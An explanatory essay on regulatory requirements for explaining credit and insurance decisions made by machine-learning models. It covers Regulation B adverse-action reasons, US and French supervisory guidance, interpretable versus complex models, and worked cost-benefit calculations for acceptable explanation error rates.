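American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

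The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

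For credit scoring systems, the commentary accepts two methods of finding the principal reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

| | Payment record | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 | 15 |
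| Average for applicants who just passed | 25 | 36 | 24 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 38 | 22 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The first method ranks debt first, income second and the payment record last, while the second method reverses that order. If the lender names two reasons, it can lawfully choose debt and income or the payment record and income. Each list is correct for the comparison its method makes, so the regulation allows lenders some of the same freedom that makes feature attributions hard to interpret.

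For a scorecard that adds up points, the two methods match feature attribution exactly. If SHAP compares the applicant with all applicants, each factor's score is the applicant's points minus the average, which is the second method's shortfall with a minus sign. If the baseline is people who narrowly passed, SHAP gives the first method. A lender with an additive scorecard can therefore use SHAP to pick its reasons and be sure the commentary accepts the method, as long as it ranks only the negative scores.

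A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so neither method applies directly. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of either one, but it doesn't specify how similar they must be or how to compare them when the two standard methods can't be run. A lender could show that its method matches the standard ones on an additive scorecard, but that would be limited evidence about a complex model such as boosted trees.

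Some lenders also refuse anyone with a particular problem, such as a bankruptcy, whatever their score. The commentary requires them to disclose that factor. The three-input lender treats late payments this way, so it would have to cite late payments to applicants 1 and 2. It would not have to tell applicant 2 that unsteady income and high debt would have led to a refusal even without late payments, unless those facts also count as principal reasons.

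The regulation requires lenders to tell applicants what counted against them, but not what they could change to get approved. A letter can comply by accurately naming four factors even if changing them would not lead to approval. Following the official commentary in good faith also protects lenders from liability, so they have a reason to prefer a method close to the two in the commentary over one that might be more useful to applicants.

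### The consumer bureau's circulars

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, took the view that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying that its model is too complex or opaque to explain. In a footnote, the bureau noted that methods that explain a model after it has been built only approximate it. Lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

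In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if it doesn't reflect the real reason. If a model refused someone because of unusual spending data, for example, "insufficient income" would be the wrong explanation even if it were the closest one on the form.

In the circulars, the bureau interpreted existing law and did not create new duties. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice in May 2025, so lenders should confirm the status of any circular before relying on it. Regulation B and its commentary require specific and accurate reasons regardless of the circulars. Without the circulars, however, no official text directly requires lenders to validate an approximate explanation.

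Outside credit, American courts have sometimes accepted a decision without an explanation of the software behind it. Górski cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The courts let the program's owner keep its workings secret because the decision had a separate rationale. When a lender refuses a borrower only because of a score, there is no separate rationale.

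### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors mainly want to know whether a model is reliable enough for the bank to use. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told banks to use sensitivity analysis where appropriate when building and validating models. Small changes in the inputs should keep the output within an expected range, and an unexpectedly large change in the output could indicate an unstable model.

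The 2011 guidance gave sensitivity analysis a larger role for models bought from vendors. A bank might not be able to see the vendor's code, so it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking (comparing the model with others). This advice was practical because both methods only require querying the model. The guidance did not set a minimum number of queries or an acceptable margin of error.

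On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text does not mention sensitivity analysis. It says that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

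The agencies do not define interpretability measures, but sensitivity analysis and feature attribution both seem to qualify, so a bank can continue to use them. Benchmarking is a weaker substitute if the aim is to explain decisions. Thackshanaramana found, by comparing SHAP rankings, that two models can make identical predictions for different reasons, so agreement with another model doesn't show that the bank understands its own.

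SR 26-2 describes it as sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with real outcomes. The agencies acknowledge that the vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology, but they no longer suggest sensitivity analysis as a way around this. Comparing predictions with outcomes shows whether borrowers default as often as the model predicts, but not why the model refused a particular applicant.

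The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

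Under the exclusion, SR 26-2 would offer a bank that used a large language model to decide on loans only the general advice that its own risk management should determine the controls. Regulation B would still require the bank to give applicants accurate principal reasons, and the bank could not safely copy these from the model's own account of its decision.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its handbook on model risk. It announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

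### Insurance supervisors

In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on supervising AI. It advises that insurers should be able to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully and should suit each explanation to the recipient. The paper recommends matching the level of scrutiny to the risk, but it does not specify an explanation method or a minimum fidelity. It supports the association's existing principles without adding requirements, so an insurer's binding duties still come from national law and, in the EU, from the rights described above.

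## How much approximation to accept for a given decision

Neither European nor American rules set a maximum error rate for explanations, so a firm that relies on approximations has to set its own. It could instead use a model simple enough to explain exactly. Whether that is better depends on how much accuracy the firm would lose and how much harm wrong explanations would do.

### The case for interpretable models

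In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. The makers of an interpretable model restrict its form, for example to a few rules or a short table of points, so that people can follow it. An explanation that always agreed with a complex model could replace it, but one that agrees in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and its reader can't tell which cases those are.

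This is a strong argument against using a simple imitation to explain a complex model, but a weaker one against narrower statements. "We would have approved you with a clean payment record" can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands, and one query confirms it. A firm can therefore respond to the argument by making narrower claims or by changing its model.

Rudin's practical evidence is harder to answer. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, nearly three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

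Interpretable models can lead to better predictions. When Rudin worked on forecasting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Seeing what the models were doing helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that vendors profit from secrecy. One proposed remedy is to ban complex models from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder one is to make firms report how accurate their interpretable alternatives were. Lenders would then at least have to try such models, and supervisors could see how much accuracy the complex model adds.

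Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, argues that avoiding black boxes is often ideal but unachievable in practice. The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, ran the sprint as a contest in which teams tried to explain credit models only by querying them. The models were built with four banks and had between 7 and 322 inputs. But the organisers deliberately left the models' accuracy out of the contest, so the contest gives no evidence that the banks needed models that complex.

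### What simpler models give up

Researchers often compare credit models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares interpretable models with boosted trees on 40 data sets, 16 of them synthetic. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses data on credit defaults in Taiwan and on who has a bank account in four East African countries.

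| Data | Simpler model | AUC of simpler model | AUC of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 data sets | explainable boosting machine | 0.919 | 0.917 |
| 40 data sets | the less accurate of two more compact models | 0.905 | 0.917 |
| Credit defaults, Taiwan | logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Bank accounts, East Africa | logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.873 |

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns a separate curve for each input, usually with a few interactions between pairs of inputs. On average, it ranked borrowers as accurately as boosted trees did. Logistic regression did considerably worse on the Taiwanese data, where boosted trees put about six more pairs of borrowers in every hundred in the right order. A lender that compares its complex model only with logistic regression may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable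 model.

An average over 40 data sets may not hold for one lender's records. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A lender may have to try several, and the methods that search for the smallest models take significantly longer to train.

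Complex models are also improving. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. Two tabular foundation models performed best on average. These are networks trained in advance on a huge variety of tables, and they use a lender's past cases to predict new ones without retraining. Their advantage was largest where the lender had few cases or few defaults, so a lender with a small or new loan book has the most to lose by ruling them out.

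*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses a foundation model to pick past cases similar to a new applicant's, then derives a simple additive rule from them. That rule produces the applicant's score, so it explains the score exactly. But each applicant gets a different rule, which does little to help a validator understand the whole system, and the choice of similar cases still depends on the foundation model.

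Kanziga and colleagues instead combine a logistic regression with a correction from boosted trees. Their hybrid was about as accurate as boosted trees alone. For each person, they calculate how much of the prediction comes from the regression:

regression's probability / (regression's probability + size of the correction).

If the regression gives 50 per cent and the correction is five points, the regression accounts for 91 per cent of the prediction. When that share is below 70 per cent, the prediction counts as driven by machine learning. In the East African data, people with no more than primary education were 32 percentage points more likely to have such a prediction than people with more schooling, and rural residents were 18 points more likely than urban ones.

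Part of this gap may come from the formula, because the same five-point correction leaves a share of only 50 per cent if the regression starts from 5 per cent. Even so, a lender using this hybrid could give exact explanations mostly to some groups and approximate ones mostly to others.

### Waivers for clearly better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting supervisors waive part of their explainability standards for a model that is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and falls only a little short of the standards. They argue that banning such models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk well and serving customers better.

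To get a waiver, a bank might have to compare its model with simpler challenger models under very different conditions. It would then keep testing whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs, and strengthen human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme conditions. If a model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly after finding a relevant flaw.

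The proposal lets each supervisor decide how large a shortfall is acceptable and how large an improvement is significant. Some supervisors are stricter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. They also cite a suggestion by international insurance supervisors that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. Insurers would still base their decisions on the traditional models, so they would have to explain only those models.

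A comparison of accuracy can also leave out effects on the market. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) argues that opaque scores can strengthen a provider's market power because they make it hard for customers, competitors and regulators to evaluate the provider. A bank applying for a waiver has no reason to take this effect into account.

### Judging results instead of explanations

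Croxson, Bracke and Jung argue in *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (UK Financial Conduct Authority, 2019) that the aim should be "sufficient interpretability". How much is sufficient depends on the decision and on who wants the explanation. A critically ill patient may reasonably prefer a slightly more accurate diagnosis to one that a doctor can explain. Nobody fully understands how some drugs work, but people take them because trials have shown that they are effective.

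The comparison with drugs is less convincing for refusals. A drug trial follows patients who took the drug and patients who did not, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Credit modellers call this problem reject inference, and Baesens and colleagues list it among the challenges of predicting defaults. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it would bear the losses. Good average results also don't help someone whose file contains another person's late payments.

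Testing results is more useful when outcomes eventually become known and nobody needs a reason for a single decision. A bank can count how many of its existing borrowers default and compare that with its model's forecast. The bank still needs some understanding of the model to judge whether the forecast will hold in new conditions.

### Approximate explanations as false assurance

Some critics think approximate explanations can do more harm than no explanation. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue that every explanation method fails in several ways and that laws demanding explanations ignore this. They expect firms to buy half-finished tools to meet a legal threshold, and the public to believe that someone understands the models. They want governments to state what explanations must achieve, taking account of what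 is technically possible.

In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) want policy to distinguish models that are explainable by design from explanations added afterwards, especially for high-impact decisions. All three work for PolyML, which develops explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in that distinction.

Approximate explanations can give false assurance, largely when they are presented without an error rate. In FinRegLab's tests, the better SHAP tools identified the drivers of refusals far more reliably than random choice. A firm that measures and reports how often its explanations fail gives readers some information and a reason to treat it with caution. If the firm withheld explanations altogether, applicants could not spot even an obvious mistake.

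### The French supervisor's four levels

The ACPR's (2020) discussion paper on governing AI in finance sets out four levels of explanation. The right level depends on who receives the explanation and what could go wrong.

| Level | Question | How a firm can answer it | ACPR's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it behave? | observing its outputs, or an information sheet | a customer offered compensation by an insurer |
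| 2. Justification | Why did it produce this result? | simplified reasons, perhaps with a counterfactual | a customer given an insurance quote; directors approving a capital model |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | explanation methods and a study of the model's structure | an auditor examining claims or alerts about suspect assets |
| 4. Replication | How can someone prove that it works correctly? | line-by-line review of the code, all the data and the model's parameters | the team validating a capital model |

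The level describes the explanation, so the same model can be explained at different levels. A bank could explain a decision tree at level 4 by going through every branch, or at level 1 by saying only that it uses a tree with certain inputs.

The levels help a firm match the depth of an explanation to its audience, such as a customer or an auditor, but they don't measure accuracy. A level 2 justification can name the wrong fact, and a level 3 approximation can be poor. The ACPR lists accuracy separately as a quality of a good explanation but sets no figure for it.

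Some of the suggested levels are also debatable. The ACPR considers level 1 enough for a customer who receives a compensation offer, even though international insurance guidance emphasizes explaining claims decisions. *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020) reports that the 26 written replies to the ACPR's consultation supported its principles. It lists banks, technology suppliers, consultants, professional associations and research institutes as respondents, but no consumer groups.

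### Weighing costs and benefits

Beaudouin and colleagues propose three steps for deciding how much explanation is worth providing. First, a firm describes the context: the audience, the harm the system could do, the law, and any operational need for explanations, such as safety certification. It then reviews the available technical methods. Finally, it chooses global and local explanations whose benefits to society exceed their costs.

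They identify seven kinds of cost:

- designing the explanations and building them into the system
- losing predictive accuracy
- storing records of decisions, which can conflict with privacy law
- revealing trade secrets
- helping people to game the system
- creating precedents that limit later decisions
- delaying new products

Beaudouin and colleagues expect that the benefits will often outweigh these costs for high-impact decisions. Their list is useful because firms easily overlook some of the costs, such as keeping records. But all of these costs would arise even if every explanation were true, so a firm deciding how much approximation to accept must also count the harm done by false explanations.

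### A procedure for setting a limit

A firm can turn these ideas into a procedure with seven steps:

1. Name the question that the explanation has to answer, and who is asking it.
2. Choose the property that must hold, such as "the stated change would have reversed the decision".
3. Estimate the harm of a wrong explanation, and how often someone would correct it in time.
4. Set a limit on the share of explanations that may be wrong.
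5. Decide what evidence would show that the explanations are within the limit.
6. Add safeguards for the errors that remain.
7. Name in advance the result that would make the firm replace the model.

If a firm sends *N* explanations a year, a share *e* of them are wrong, someone corrects a share *c* of the errors in time, and each uncorrected error does harm worth *h*, the yearly harm is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*.

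Suppose a complex model is worth *G* more per year than the best interpretable model, which the firm can explain without error. The complex model is then worth keeping only if its error rate is below

*G* / [*N* × (1 − *c*) × *h*].

The firm should set its limit well below this break-even rate, because *h* and *G* are rough estimates. It should also apply the limit separately to each group large enough to test. If 100,000 people are refused and 2 per cent of them get a wrong explanation, 2,000 people are misinformed. If they all belong to a group of 10,000, the error rate for that group is 20 per cent.

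No supervisor has set the limits in the three cases below. They are illustrations, as are the sums of money.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile operator refuses 100,000 people a year a contract costing €10 a month, like the one CK was refused in Austria. A refused customer asks how different data would have changed the result. If the operator answers with a counterfactual, the stated change must be one that would have reversed the refusal. One query to the model checks this. At a thousand queries a second, checking all 100,000 letters takes 100 seconds, so the operator has no reason to accept any false counterfactuals, even for a cheap contract.

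Suppose each letter also names a main reason. The operator counts it as wrong if the named fact is not part of any minimal sufficient reason, meaning that it made no difference to the refusal. Errors of this kind are harder to check for, so the operator tests a sample with an exact solver. If 2 per cent of main reasons are wrong and customer service corrects a quarter of those in time, 1,500 people remain misinformed. At €20 each for wasted time and trouble, the harm is €30,000 a year.

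If the complex model avoids 500 more unpaid contracts a year than a simple points system, at €120 each, it saves an extra €60,000 a year. The break-even error rate is then 4 per cent, and a limit of 2 per cent seems reasonable. To be 99 per cent confident that the error rate is below that limit, the operator needs to check 228 random cases and find no errors.

But the same score might also affect the customer's loans, particularly if it comes from a credit agency. A wrong reason could then leave a damaging error in the customer's file, and the average harm might be €200. The break-even rate would fall to 0.4 per cent, making the 2 per cent limit far too loose. Halving the break-even rate gives a limit of 0.2 per cent, which takes 2,301 error-free cases to demonstrate.

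The main safeguards are to let customers see and correct their data and have the operator rerun the model. If the operator can't meet its limit, it should switch to the points system. It also can't use this arithmetic to justify giving a reason it knows to be false, because European law requires it to describe the procedure it actually applied.

### A refused mortgage

An applicant who is refused a mortgage usually wants to know what to do before applying again, so the lender has to name a change that the applicant can make and that would lead to approval. If the lender names the wrong change, the applicant might spend their savings paying off a loan, still be refused, and no longer have a deposit.

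Suppose the lender refuses 5,000 people a year and corrects a fifth of its wrong explanations in time. An uncorrected error does €5,000 of harm on average. The complex model avoids ten more defaults a year than the best interpretable model, and each default costs €20,000, so using the complex model saves €200,000 a year. The break-even error rate is 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, 100 people would get a wrong explanation, 80 of them would not hear of the mistake in time, and the harm would be €400,000.

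The result depends heavily on the estimates, as the break-even rates in this table show.

| Harm per uncorrected error | 2 fewer defaults a year | 10 fewer defaults a year | 50 fewer defaults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| €5,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| €20,000 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.25% |

If the best interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the complex one, the left-hand column applies and the lender can tolerate very few errors. The lender would need more than 9,200 error-free cases, or nearly two years of refusals, to demonstrate an error rate of 0.05 per cent. Unless a solver can check every letter, the lender could not show that it meets such a limit and should use the interpretable model. The right-hand column is closer to the situation Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have in mind for waivers. Even there, few people would accept a lender that misinforms a quarter of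 its refused applicants, whatever the totals are.

The totals also don't show that the lender keeps most of the €200,000 while applicants bear the harm. A lender that counted each euro of harm to applicants twice would halve every figure in the table. But avoiding a default can save a borrower from losing their home, and including that benefit would raise the figures.

With the middle estimates, the lender might set an error limit of 0.5 per cent, or 25 people a year. It would need 919 error-free cases to support that limit. It could also promise to honour its explanations for a year, even if it retrains the model, and have a member of staff check that the advice is realistic before the letter goes out. If sampled errors rise above 1 per cent and the lender can't quickly bring them down, it should switch to the interpretable model.

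### A model that sets a bank's capital

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites research suggesting that better default predictions from machine learning could lower these requirements by 12.4 to 17 per cent. The bank and its supervisor need to know whether such a model understates losses, especially in a recession, and they cannot learn this from a list of the main reasons for individual predictions.

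The ACPR recommends level 4 for the team that validates a capital model. Reviewing every line of code can show that the software does what its designers intended, but not that the design will work in a recession. The bank therefore also needs a property it can test, for example that higher unemployment or lower house prices never reduce the capital the model calculates. Sensitivity analysis can find violations of this property, and a verifier can sometimes rule them out over a range of conditions.

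Mistakes in calculating a bank's capital requirement are hard to correct, because a bank that discovers in a recession that it has too little capital may be unable to raise more. The limit on approximation error should be a sum of money rather than a share of explanations that may be inaccurate. One way to enforce it is an output floor, which stops a bank's own model from reducing its requirement below a set percentage of the figure from the regulator's standard method. The Basel III rules set the floor at 72.5 per cent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allowing such models only for certain kinds of risk.

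Suppose the standard method requires €1,000 million, the bank's existing model gives €900 million, and a new machine-learning model gives €747 million, 17 per cent less than the existing model. The ordinary floor of €725 million has no effect because the new figure is above it. If the existing model was right, the bank is €153 million short.

| Floor | Capital the bank must hold | Shortfall if the existing model was right | Saving compared with the existing model |
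|---|---|---|---|
| 72.5% | €747 million | €153 million | €153 million |
| 80% | €800 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| 85% | €850 million | €50 million | €50 million |
| 90% | €900 million | none | none |

The last two columns match because any capital the bank saves is capital it would lack if the new model were wrong. A supervisor willing to risk a shortfall of €50 million would choose a floor of 85 per cent. The supervisor could lower the floor as evidence about the model accumulates.

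The bank should keep its existing model running so that it can switch back at once, and agree beforehand on what would trigger the switch. If the new model predicts that 1 per cent of 20,000 loans will default in a year, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of more than 233. But defaults rise together in a recession, so more than 233 defaults wouldn't prove the model wrong. The bank should still switch back while it investigates, because a shortage of capital is most dangerous in a recession.
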